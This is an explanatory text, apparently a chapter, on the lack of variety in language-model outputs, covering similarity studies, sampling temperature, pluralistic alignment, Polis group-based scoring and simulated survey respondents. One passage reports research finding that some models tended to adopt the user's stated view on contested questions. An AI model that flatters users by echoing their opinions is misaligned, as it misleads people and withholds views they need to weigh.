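These questions have no answer key, so Karouzos and colleagues could not tell how much of the lost variety was viewpoints rather than mistakes. An AI judge preferred the final models' answers to the base model's more than 80 percent of the time, and some of the missing variety may have been rambling. The final Think model's answers to PRISM prompts still tended to contradict one another, which could mean that it still expressed different opinions or merely that it was inconsistent.

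## How similar are different models' answers, and can sampling restore variety?

When a language model gives nearly the same answer to a question 50 times, asking a second model may add variety, depending on how the models differ. Suppose ten models are each asked repeatedly to name a tree. If each always names a tree that no other model names, together they give ten answers. This is between-type variation, with models in place of types. If all ten instead choose among the same twenty trees with the same probabilities, the variation is within-type, and asking all ten gives no more variety than asking one of them ten times as often.

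In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar different models' answers are and how much one model's answers vary when it is sampled repeatedly. They collected 26,070 questions that people had asked a chatbot and that have many acceptable answers. More than half were requests for creative content. They then had more than 70 models answer 100 of these questions 50 times each, and they report 25 of the models in detail. As Karouzos and colleagues did with Olmo 3, they scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The score is close to 1 when two answers mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

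Within a single model, the average similarity of the 50 answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, averaged 0.81. For comparison, answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

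Jiang and colleagues also pooled 1,250 answers to each question, 50 from each of the 25 models, and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated that they would have come from about 22 if it made no difference which model had written an answer. The models' answers therefore overlap but still differ somewhat from model to model.

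### Metaphors about time

In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues asked the 25 models for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions, they saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this description. They had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of the answers, a thief in 4.5 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent. There were 144 different comparisons, although one model that answered with long lists supplied more than a third of the mentions. In a new test with 15 newer models, a river appeared in 80.5 percent of answers. The answers therefore have one dominant idea and many rare ones, not two clusters. This matters for the remedy, because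 changing only how people question a model can bring out ideas that it already produces occasionally.

Schaeffer and colleagues also criticize the similarity scores. Two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a length and style, so they score well above 0.2 even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas, such as describing time as a river and as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 percent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains. But neither study compared the models with people, who have also described time as a river since antiquity. Time also produced some of the least varied answers among the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

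### One word from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids having to measure meaning by asking for a single word. The study gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and counted exact matches. Oak made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and hammer 95 percent for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80 percent of replies, and in the median category the top answer accounted for 58 percent. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

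Even the exceptions were alike. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it named mustard 91 percent of the time.

Parikh compared models by scoring each answer by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is roughly the share of the other models' answers that match it. An answer that matches half of the others scores 1 bit, and each additional bit means the answer is half as common. The last column of the table converts the average score back into a share.

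| Kind of model | Number | Average surprisal | Equivalent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for personas or by online communities | 6 | 2.50 bits | 18% |
| Small open models | 11 | 2.33 bits | 20% |
| Chinese labs | 27 | 1.59 bits | 33% |
| Enterprise models | 7 | 1.56 bits | 34% |
| Leading US labs | 53 | 1.54 bits | 34% |

The major American and Chinese labs barely differ on this measure. Individual models differ much more, from 1.00 bit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while several fifth-generation Claude models became less so. Parikh found no reliable trend across all the companies once he separated small models from flagships. Further training of a base model can change its score a lot, since two DeepSeek models built on the same base scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits.

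A model can score high by consistently giving unusual answers or by varying its answers at random. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight attempts, while most models gave other answers. WizardLM-2, a community favourite, scored 3.04 bits in normal use but only 0.94 when Parikh asked for its most probable answer each time, the lowest score of any model in that test. Its most probable answers were therefore very conventional, and its variety came from chance.

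Parikh also compared the models' answers in 20 categories with those from a study in which American students listed examples of each category. The most common answer made up 36 percent of the students' first responses and 69 percent of the models' answers. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14 percent of the students, but it accounted for only 3 of 828 model answers. The models varied more than the students when naming a country, because two thirds of the students named their own. The comparison is not exact, since the students were making lists and the models had to give one word. But the students were a narrow group, and a broader population would probably have given more varied answers.

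### Common answers and minority views

Similar answers to creative prompts do not by themselves show that language models erase political or moral minorities. People who think of an orange before an apple are not a group with shared interests. A model that always names oak when asked for a tree might still describe several positions on abortion fairly. Another model might write original metaphors but defend the same position every time. To test whether models lose minority views, researchers need to ask questions on which people disagree and know what share of people hold each view.

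*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) comes closer, because it used questions from opinion surveys. A model answered each of 20 questions as five different personas, 50 times per persona. In 57 of the 100 combinations of question and persona, it gave the same answer every time. This repetition may not be a fault if the persona stands for one person, since a real person would also repeat most of their opinions if asked 50 times. It is a fault when the persona stands for many people who disagree, as each type did in the New York simulation.

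### Raising the temperature

A user can often make a model's answers more random by raising a setting called the temperature, T. It changes the odds between any two possible next tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1 the odds stay the same, and at higher temperatures they move towards even. In the earlier example, preference training turned a 60/40 split between a park and a tax cut into about 98/2. A temperature of 10 would undo this by taking the tenth root of the odds, but only if "park" and "tax" were the only tokens the model could write. Suppose it could also write any of 100,000 tokens that make no sense there, and that these share 0.1 percent of the probability equally.

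| Temperature | Park | Tax cut | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 4.7% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 1.2% | 90% |

At a temperature of 2, the tax cut makes up 12 percent of the sensible answers, but the model gives it less often than it did at the start. Each nonsensical token is still very unlikely, but there are so many that together they have most of the probability.

The usual precaution against nonsense is to discard all but the most probable tokens before drawing one. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, a study of 14 models, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this often fails because suitable and unsuitable tokens are mixed together in the probability ranking. A strict cutoff loses unusual but sensible continuations, and a loose one lets in nonsense.

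They also proved that a perfect ranking of tokens would not be enough if probabilities fall by a constant factor from each token to the next in that ranking. In that idealised case, a model that almost never makes a mistake loses at least about half its possible variety at every point where it has a choice. After ten such points, its answers are effectively spread over at most about a thousandth of the valid ones.

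Raising the temperature can sharply reduce the share of valid answers. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), an increase of 0.5 cut that share by 87 percentage points for one model and 91 for another, but did not change it for a third. Higher temperatures may also vary the presentation of answers more than their content. When researchers asked models for numerical ratings in *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), a higher temperature mainly changed the format and length of the replies, while the ratings stayed largely the same.

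Many users cannot change the temperature. Parikh found that 47 of the 105 models he tested, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5, showed no change when he requested a temperature of zero.

### Asking for several answers at once

Asking for a list works better, probably because the model can consider what it has already written. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, collected 50 answers per question from each of 18 open models. They scored each model by adding up the quality of its distinct answers and dividing by the best possible score for 50 answers. The best model scored 18.5 percent when asked for one answer at a time, 19.7 percent when asked for two at a time and 23.8 percent when asked to list as many as it could. Quality declined later in the list, so a user who needs one good answer may do better to ask for one.

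For someone simulating a population, a list also fails to show how common each view is, since a view gets one line whether 2 percent or 60 percent of people hold it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking the model to write a probability beside each answer, so that a program can draw one answer in proportion to those probabilities. The paper traces the lack of variety partly to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text.

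Letting a program do the drawing makes sense because it can follow set proportions exactly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model told to choose between answers in set proportions, such as 30/70, gave the same answer in over 94 percent of separate calls for every such target. But in verbalized sampling the model also writes the probabilities, and they may not match the shares of real people who hold each view. The method also asks for several answers at once, so an improvement over single answers may come from the list rather than the probabilities.

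Asking for originality adds less variety than it first appears to. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images. The two most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and they could classify fewer answers than before. When Parikh asked 44 models for an "unusual" fruit, he got 12 different fruits instead of four, but durian and rambutan made up 78 percent of the answers.

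### Mixing models

Mixing models helps only if they tend to give different answers. At the rate in Parikh's census, three models answering independently would all answer "oak" about 86 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues tested mixing more directly by splitting the 50 answers between the two models with the best average scores. This raised the score from 23.8 to 25.6 percent on one set of questions but lowered it from 47.0 to 45.6 percent on another.

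Choosing the best model for each question did much better, reaching 33.0 and 59.6 percent, but it required collecting and scoring answers from all 18 models. A program trained to predict the best model for each question reached 26.3 percent on held-out questions from the first set, compared with 23.8 percent for the best single model. Parikh's results suggest that adding a lightly tuned model would increase variety more than adding another major assistant, but would make the answers somewhat less reliable. About a third of Phi-4's answers appeared in no other model's output, and in a sample of 22 of these, 15 were valid. A later section considers groups that mix models for deliberation.

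Having one model reason in several languages may also increase variety. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), this gave about as much variety at a temperature of 1 as reasoning in English did at a temperature of 2.

### Larger models and a remedy in training

Using a larger model does not reliably restore variety. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared Qwen and Llama models of different sizes before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They asked for stories and measured the variety of features such as setting, genre and the main character's name. Larger models wrote more varied stories before tuning but less varied ones after it, whether the researchers asked for a story directly or had the model brainstorm first. Asking for several stories at once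 increased variety, but the tuned models' stories were still less varied than those of the untuned models. With this method, variety still fell with size in Qwen but stayed about the same in Llama.

Springer and colleagues' explanation is that instruction tuning teaches a model both how to answer and which subjects to choose. Larger models fit the tuning examples more closely, so they also copy more of the examples' narrow range of subjects. To separate the two, the researchers add short tags to the pre-training text describing features such as topic, location and the people involved. The model learns to write tags as well as text. During instruction tuning, it sees tags on the example answers but is not trained to predict them. When a user later asks for a story, the model first writes some tags, drawing on the variety of the pre-training text, and then writes a story to fit them.

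In their largest test model, this recovered about 85 percent of the variety that ordinary tuning removed. Average accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests barely changed, at 62.3 percent instead of 62.4. However, most of the benefit disappeared when the tags were missing from pre-training, so developers cannot simply add the method to an existing model. Even the largest test model was tiny by current standards, with 2.5 billion parameters, and the tests measured variety in stories and general conversation, not in moral or political views.

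### Do people who write with models become more alike?

Several experiments suggest that using a model makes people's work more alike. Parikh cites a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which writers helped by GPT-4 produced better stories, but the stories were more alike. He also cites research in which people who used a model to generate ideas became more alike without noticing. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that writing with an instruction-tuned model reduced the variety of content, which Parikh attributes to the model's post-training.

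A larger experiment, published in 2025 by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, suggests the opposite. More than 800 people read ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants and then came up with their own, which the researchers passed on to later participants. Seeing many AI ideas made the collection of ideas more varied, though it did not make individual ideas more creative. Seeing only a few did not increase variety. The participants read the model's ideas but did not write with it, so they may have had more reason to look for something different than a writer who can accept a suggestion unchanged.

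## What would it mean for an AI system to represent a divided public?

A model that can give many different answers still has to give each user a particular one. Suppose the town with the budget surplus polls its residents on four proposals. A park gets 55 percent support, a tax cut 20 percent, paying off debt 15 percent and an evening bus service 10 percent. A resident then asks an AI assistant how the town should spend the money.

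An assistant that always recommended the park would give the most common view and leave out 45 percent of the town. Ordinary preference training pushes models toward this because it amplifies majority answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three alternatives. Pluralistic alignment is work on making AI systems serve people whose values differ, instead of one averaged set of preferences.

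### Three ways to answer the same question

Under Overton pluralism, the assistant presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. The resident would read about all four proposals, but a plain list would give the park and the bus equal space even though the park has more than five times the support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, which they said models at the time struggled to do.

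Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable. One proposed method is to survey people, cluster their replies, and keep the answers that pass a minimum level of support. Both steps can remove a small view. Clustering might merge the bus with the park as "better public services", and a 12 percent threshold would drop the bus altogether. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give answers that cover a range of reasonable views, but the training does not determine which views should be included.

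Under steerable pluralism, the assistant answers from a viewpoint the user requests. A resident could ask what someone without a car would want and hear about the bus. This works only for viewpoints that the developer allows and the user thinks to request. If the choices are "conservative", "progressive" and "environmentalist", a night-shift worker who needs the bus may not fit any of them. Broad labels also hide disagreement, since some conservatives would rather pay off the debt than cut taxes.

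Developers may get a better set of representative types by grouping people according to their judgements. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) describes a method that infers a short written account of each person's values from their past ratings, then groups people by those accounts. These groups predicted ratings far better than the same number of demographic groups. But a fixed number of groups can still leave out someone with an unusual combination of values.

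Under distributional pluralism, the assistant gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. Of every 100 residents who ask, about 55 hear that the town should build a park and ten hear that it should run a bus. The answers match the population's proportions across all the conversations, but each resident hears only one. A resident would have to ask 29 times to have a 95 percent chance of hearing about the bus.

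The developer must also choose which population to represent. The town's residents are an obvious choice here, but a chatbot with users all over the world has no obvious equivalent. For many open questions, nobody has measured how common each answer is.

| Form of pluralism | What one resident hears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | All four proposals | How many people support each one |
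| Steerable | A proposal that fits the requested viewpoint | Anyone whose viewpoint is not on the menu |
| Distributional | One proposal, drawn with odds of 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent | The other three proposals |

An assistant could combine the forms by listing all four proposals with their percentages, which would suit this question well. But percentages depend on how someone sorts the answers. Sorensen illustrates distributional pluralism by asking whether governments should moderate social media. 45 percent say yes, to stop threats to public safety, 32 percent say no, to protect free speech, and 9 percent say yes, to prevent misinformation. A yes-or-no count would merge the first and last groups into a majority of 54 percent, although they want governments to remove different things. The example does not list the views of the other 14 percent.

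### Why keep views that few people hold?

One reason is that if a system serves everyone, people with unusual views have the same claim to good service as anyone else. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a model that leaves out careful caveats because 60 percent of raters preferred direct answers, although the other 40 percent wanted the caveats.

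Most people are in a minority on something. If the public splits 60/40 on three unrelated issues, 78 percent of people are in the minority on at least one, and 6 percent on all three. A system that always follows the majority would therefore fail most people on some issues and a few people on nearly all of them.

Another reason is legitimacy. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) draws on a tradition in which a collective decision is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in deliberating about it. Residents who want the bus may accept losing a vote, but they have more reason to object if the assistant that everyone consulted beforehand never mentioned their proposal.

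A small group may also have much more at stake. Suppose the park is worth one unit of benefit to each of its 55 supporters, while the bus is worth eight units to each of its ten supporters because they cannot get home from work without it. The bus provides 80 units of benefit and the park 55, but a poll that only counts supporters does not show this. Asking people how strongly they feel helps only partly, because they have a reason to exaggerate.

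The people with the most at stake may have the least influence over the system. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected by a model have the least opportunity to correct it.

Finally, the minority may be right. The 15 percent who want to pay off the debt may have noticed that its interest rate is about to rise. If the assistant leaves out their argument, other residents cannot judge it. Sorensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. They also warn against many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. If one model advises hundreds of towns, an argument it leaves out may disappear from all their debates.

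### When should a minority view give way?

Some disagreement is error. If 10 percent of residents think the surplus is twice its actual size, the assistant should correct them instead of presenting their figure as another perspective.

Sorensen and colleagues try to separate these cases by distinguishing correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it.

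Both definitions rely partly on popularity, so a near-universal mistake would count as correct, and a popular falsehood could count as reasonable. Developers can exclude particular answers on other grounds, such as safety, but then the result depends on their judgement.

Views can also be harmful, so keeping every minority view can conflict with protecting minorities. Suppose 2 percent of a population wants to drive a religious minority out of town. A model that answered in exact proportion to public opinion would recommend this in about 20,000 of every million conversations on the subject. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting proportional answers to reasonable ones.

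Giving a poorly supported view the same space as a well-supported one can mislead people. Journalists call this false balance. It is a serious objection to presenting a bare list of answers to a scientific question, but a weaker objection when people agree on the facts and want different things.

Sometimes a decision must also settle on one option. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of ways to combine opinions, starts by observing that people sometimes need to resolve a disagreement into a single set of opinions. The town could divide its surplus in proportion to support, but a tenth of the money may not be enough to run even one bus. An AI system faces the same difficulty when a user makes a dangerous request, since it cannot both help and refuse.

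This argument supports choosing one option but gives little reason to hide the others. The council can build the park and still know that one resident in ten wanted an evening bus.

### How groups can protect a minority

Sorting people into types can hide a small group, as earlier sections showed, but it can also give a small group more influence than it would have in a simple vote, as it does in Polis, an online consultation tool. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can submit their own. Polis informed Taiwan's policy on ride-sharing. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) also lists Anthropic among Polis's users and describes a project in which roughly a thousand US adults used the tool to help draft a founding document for language models.

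Polis groups people by their votes instead of by age or income. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) describe the steps. The software fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement, places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, and uses k-means to group those who are close together. It then scores each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

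score = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

Here a₁ is the share of the first group that agrees, a₂ is the share of the second, and so on. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the nonprofit that documents Polis, presents the score as a defence against the tyranny of the majority. Suppose 100 participants form one group of 90 and another of 10.

| Statement | Agreement in the group of 90 | Agreement in the group of ten | Overall support | Score |
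|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.09 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Statement A would win a simple vote, but B scores much higher because the small group's agreement counts as much as the large group's. One more supporter of A in the small group would double A's score to 0.18, while one more in the large group would raise it by only about 0.001.

In practice, Polis adds 1 to each group's "agree" votes and 2 to its total votes, so that a group that has not voted counts as 50 percent in favour. If everyone votes, this changes the scores to about 0.15 for A and 0.46 for B. The adjustment slightly weakens the small group's opposition to A, because two extra votes change the percentage more in a group of ten than in a group of 90.

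Other platforms score a statement by the lowest level of agreement in any group. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes this rule, which gives A a score of 0.10 and B a score of 0.70. Both rules rank A and B in the same order, but Blair and colleagues show that their rankings can differ. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a statement, and the groups have 70 and 30 members. If 60 percent of each group agrees, the product used by Polis is 0.36 and the minimum is 0.60. If the 60 supporters instead include everyone in the small group and 43 percent of the large one, the product rises to 0.43 and the minimum falls to 0.43. Polis therefore rewards equal numbers of supporters in each group, which can favour a statement with more agreement in the small group over one with equal rates of agreement in both.

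Under either rule, a small group can keep a statement from scoring high by rejecting it unanimously. This protects the ten people if the statement would harm them, but they have the same power if they want to prevent newcomers from using the park, because the score reflects their votes and not their reasons.

### Who is still missing from the groups

This protection depends on the minority having its own group. Suppose everyone in the town except the ten bus supporters agrees with a statement. If Polis puts the supporters of each proposal in a separate group, the statement scores 0, ignoring the small adjustment. If it instead forms only two groups, with the 55 park supporters in one and everyone else in the other, 35 of the 45 people in the second group agree. The same votes then give the statement a score of 0.78, and the bus supporters can no longer veto it.

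The Polis software looks for between two and five groups in a conversation, but often finds only two. Gelauff collected data from 119 Polis conversations. The number of groups was recorded for 114 of them, and Polis found two groups in 85 of those.

The number of groups also depends on how the software calculates it. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. He does not claim the new numbers are more accurate, but the changes mean that a minority's influence can depend on a technical choice participants never see.

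Dissenters inside each group have no protection. Statement B has 70 percent support in both groups, so 27 people in the large group and three in the small one do not support it. Those 30 people may have nothing in common, or they may all be night-shift workers whom the statement would harm. The score is 0.49 either way. In the second case, if the software had grouped people by working hours, the night-shift workers would have formed a group with no support for B, and the score would have been 0.

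Blair and colleagues therefore object to relying on a single division of the participants. They use each statement in turn to divide people into those who agree with it and those who do not, then average the scores across all these divisions. One version, called pairwise disagreement, gives a statement credit for every pair of supporters who disagree about other things. The resulting rankings were less sensitive to missing votes than those from Polis.

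This would help the night-shift workers if several statements divided them from other residents. If only one of 100 statements did, that division would account for one hundredth of the average. The method includes many more disagreements than Polis does, but a disagreement that rarely comes up still has little effect.

Another approach is to choose a set of statements that leaves as few people as possible without one they support. Hafid and colleagues tested several methods based on a rule called justified representation. If 100 people choose five statements, the rule requires that among any 20 people who all support the same statement, at least one supports something in the final set. This is a weak guarantee, since the other 19 may support none of the chosen statements. The ten bus supporters would be too small a group for the rule to cover unless the set had at least ten statements.

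On two contested questions about protests, choosing the most popular opinions left about as many people unrepresented as choosing at random, or more. Ranking opinions by their lowest level of agreement in any political group did better, but usually not as well as methods based on justified representation. Each participant saw only a few opinions, so a model had filled in many of the votes, but Hafid and colleagues found similar results in a British dataset with complete votes.

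Views can disappear before any scoring begins. Gelauff found that in about half of the Polis conversations with a known moderation policy, organisers had to approve each new statement before other participants could see it. The software also shows some statements more often than others. Under the formula it used from 2018 to early 2025, and again from July 2026, a statement with ten "agree" votes has 121 times the priority of an equally divisive one with ten "disagree" votes. If the first ten voters oppose the evening bus, the people who need it may never see the proposal.

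### Is combining views the wrong aim?

Several critics argue that a better way of combining opinions would still not solve the main problem. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out that people use an assistant one conversation at a time. Suppose the town's assistant agrees with whatever each resident says. If everyone consults it once, 55 percent of its answers favour the park and 10 percent favour the bus. Its answers match the town's opinions perfectly, but nobody hears a view different from their own.

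Vishwarupe and colleagues want assistants to acknowledge the limits of a viewpoint, state conflicts of values openly, and change position only for a good reason. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both since replaced by newer models, tended to follow the user's view and did poorly at revising their answers for principled reasons. The argument about agreeable assistants does not depend on this test, but measuring the problem requires someone to decide which reasons are good. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this, and they still regard measures of overall diversity as necessary.

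Gârbacea draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the failure of averages. She argues that models should learn each person's preferences, within safety limits that apply to everyone. This makes sense for matters such as tone and detail, where one user's choice doesn't affect anyone else. It doesn't help the town decide how to spend its surplus, because the residents share a budget. It could also make the agreeable assistant worse by teaching it what each resident likes to hear. Gârbacea recognises the risk of filter bubbles and manipulation but considers it manageable.

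Personalisation also serves only the people who use the system. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of patients whose doctor uses a language model to take clinical notes. The patients never talk to the model, but it may affect their care, and adapting it to the doctor's preferences gives them no say.

A different interface could keep disagreement visible. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose showing several personas at once, each with a different perspective. The resident could then read a case for each of the four proposals side by side. But the personas would typically share one underlying model, which may limit how much they differ. The proposal is based on a review of earlier research, and the researchers call for studies with users.

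LaCroix argues that alignment is mainly a problem of governance. He asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", rather than simply whether it is aligned. On this view, no formula can settle the matter permanently, and the people affected need ways to contest how others set a system's goals and judge its results. This suggests a safeguard for tools like Polis. Before the council uses the scores, the bus supporters could see which group the software has put them in and ask for the results under a different grouping. The view leaves open what a developer should have the assistant say to the next resident who asks about the budget.

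## Do simulated survey respondents flatten groups or exaggerate them?

An assistant can tell a resident how much support each proposal has only if somebody has measured it. Surveys measure support, but they are slow and expensive, and response rates have been falling for decades. Some researchers and companies now use simulated respondents instead, which are language models that answer survey questions as a persona, such as a 45-year-old conservative woman with a college degree.

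Some studies have found that the models make groups look too much alike, and others that they make groups look too different. Part of the confusion is that researchers use "flattening" for two errors that can occur separately. A simulation may make the members of one group agree too much, which shrinks the within-type variation, or give different groups similar averages, which shrinks the between-type variation.

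### Early results

In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, backstories based on real survey respondents. According to Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, the model's answers matched the distribution of people's answers and the relationships between their answers to different questions. Argyle's team called this "algorithmic fidelity", and it made simulated surveys look promising.

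Later in 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions models express are closer to those of some demographic groups than others. For *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo take on personas copied from participants in the American National Election Studies and report the personas' feelings toward social and political groups. According to *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), the averages could look close to the real ones even though the variances differed. The simulated answers varied too little overall, yet Wang, Guo and McCarty report that these answers also exaggerated the emotional divide between parties and between racial groups about sevenfold.

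In 2025, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson reported that language models flatten identity groups, meaning that they portray a group as more uniform than it is.

### Comparing models with a lookup table

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested whether simulated respondents provide any information that simple statistics would not. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models, all of which now have stronger successors. They took ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. For each question, each model received the demographic profiles of about 100 real respondents and predicted each person's answer, in one version as a single choice and in another as a probability for every option.

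The main comparison was with a lookup table. For any combination of demographic traits, the table returned the most common answer among real people with those traits, or among a broader group if too few people matched. Chen and colleagues built it using half the respondents and tested it on the other half.

On the US questions, the table was right 58.9 percent of the time. The best model result matched the table, and the worst was 49.6 percent. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2 percent. On the world values questions, the table was right 38.8 percent of the time, and the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

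The second result is less bad than it sounds, because many of those questions use a ten-point scale and a near miss counts as a failure. On average, the best model missed by 1.83 points and the table by 1.74. The table also had the advantage of drawing on thousands of human answers to the same question, which wouldn't exist for a new question. The test shows that these models add little about individuals once a survey exists, but not that they are useless before one.

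The models did better at estimating how a whole population divides. Chen and colleagues scored this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap at all. When the models gave probabilities, they scored between 0.011 and 0.023 on the US questions. Chen and colleagues call this essentially the human distribution, which is a little generous, since a model that reported 62 percent support for a proposal that half of people support would score about 0.011. When the models gave single answers, they scored between 0.056 and 0.090.

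Simulated respondents also did fairly well in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), where their average answers put 22 draft questions in roughly the same order as real respondents' answers did, with a correlation of 0.71. But using a survey of Floridians after Hurricane Milton, Wang, Guo and McCarty found that an average error near zero could hide large errors in opposite directions. The models' answers were too low for people with several disadvantages at once.

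### A larger share without a larger gap

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers depends on which group people belong to, by dividing the between-type variance by the total variance. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60 to 69 percent in the models. For confidence in banks, the share was about 1.5 percent among real people and as high as 67 percent in one model.

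Chen and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate differences between groups rather than flatten them. But the share of total variation that lies between groups can also rise because the members of each group have become more alike. For example, if the variation between groups stays at 1 while the variation within them falls from 9 to 4, the between-group share rises from 10% to 20%.

| Population | Between-type variation | Within-type variation | Share explained by group | Gap between the averages |
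|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1 | 9 | 10% | 2 |
| Members more alike | 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 2 |
| Groups further apart | 18 | 9 | 67% | 8.5 |
| Members more alike, groups closer | 0.04 | 0.02 | 67% | 0.4 |

All three simulations have the same share, but the gap between groups is its real size in the first, four times that size in the second, and a fifth of it in the third. A high share alone therefore does not show that a model exaggerates the differences between groups.

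Chance can raise the share too. If 100 people fall into seven political categories that have no effect on their answers, the categories will appear to explain about 6 percent of the variation. Chen and colleagues calculated the models' shares from samples of about that size and the human shares from the full surveys. Chance cannot explain a rise from 10 percent to more than 60, but it may explain some of the median increase, which was only 3 to 10 percentage points on the US questions, depending on the model and prompt.

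Researchers have to measure the parts of the variation separately to find out which one has changed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) did this with 14,000 people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey. It turned each person's recorded traits and values into a persona, then compared a model's answers to 15 attitude questions with that person's own. The table sets the variance of the human answers at 1, and its middle two columns are derived from the published figures.

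| Source of answers | Explained by persona | Not explained | Total variance | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 73% |

The variance between personas grew to 2.4 to 3.2 times its real size, while the remaining variance shrank to about a third or less. Because variance is a squared measure, the differences between personas grew by less, to about 1.6 to 1.8 times their real size. If only the remaining variance had changed, the persona would explain 41 percent of the variance in Gemini's answers and 53 percent in GPT-5-mini's, so neither change alone accounts for the whole increase in the share that the persona explains.

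People sometimes misread questions or change their minds, and this noise lowers the share of variation in their answers that a persona can explain. But even if half of that variation were noise, the persona would explain only about 38 percent of the rest.

### Gaps that widened

The strongest evidence of exaggeration in Chen and colleagues' study is the size of the gaps between groups. For each question, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. They summarise the models' gaps as two to four times the real ones, though the median ratios for individual models ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 on the US questions and from 2.0 to 4.7 on the world values questions.

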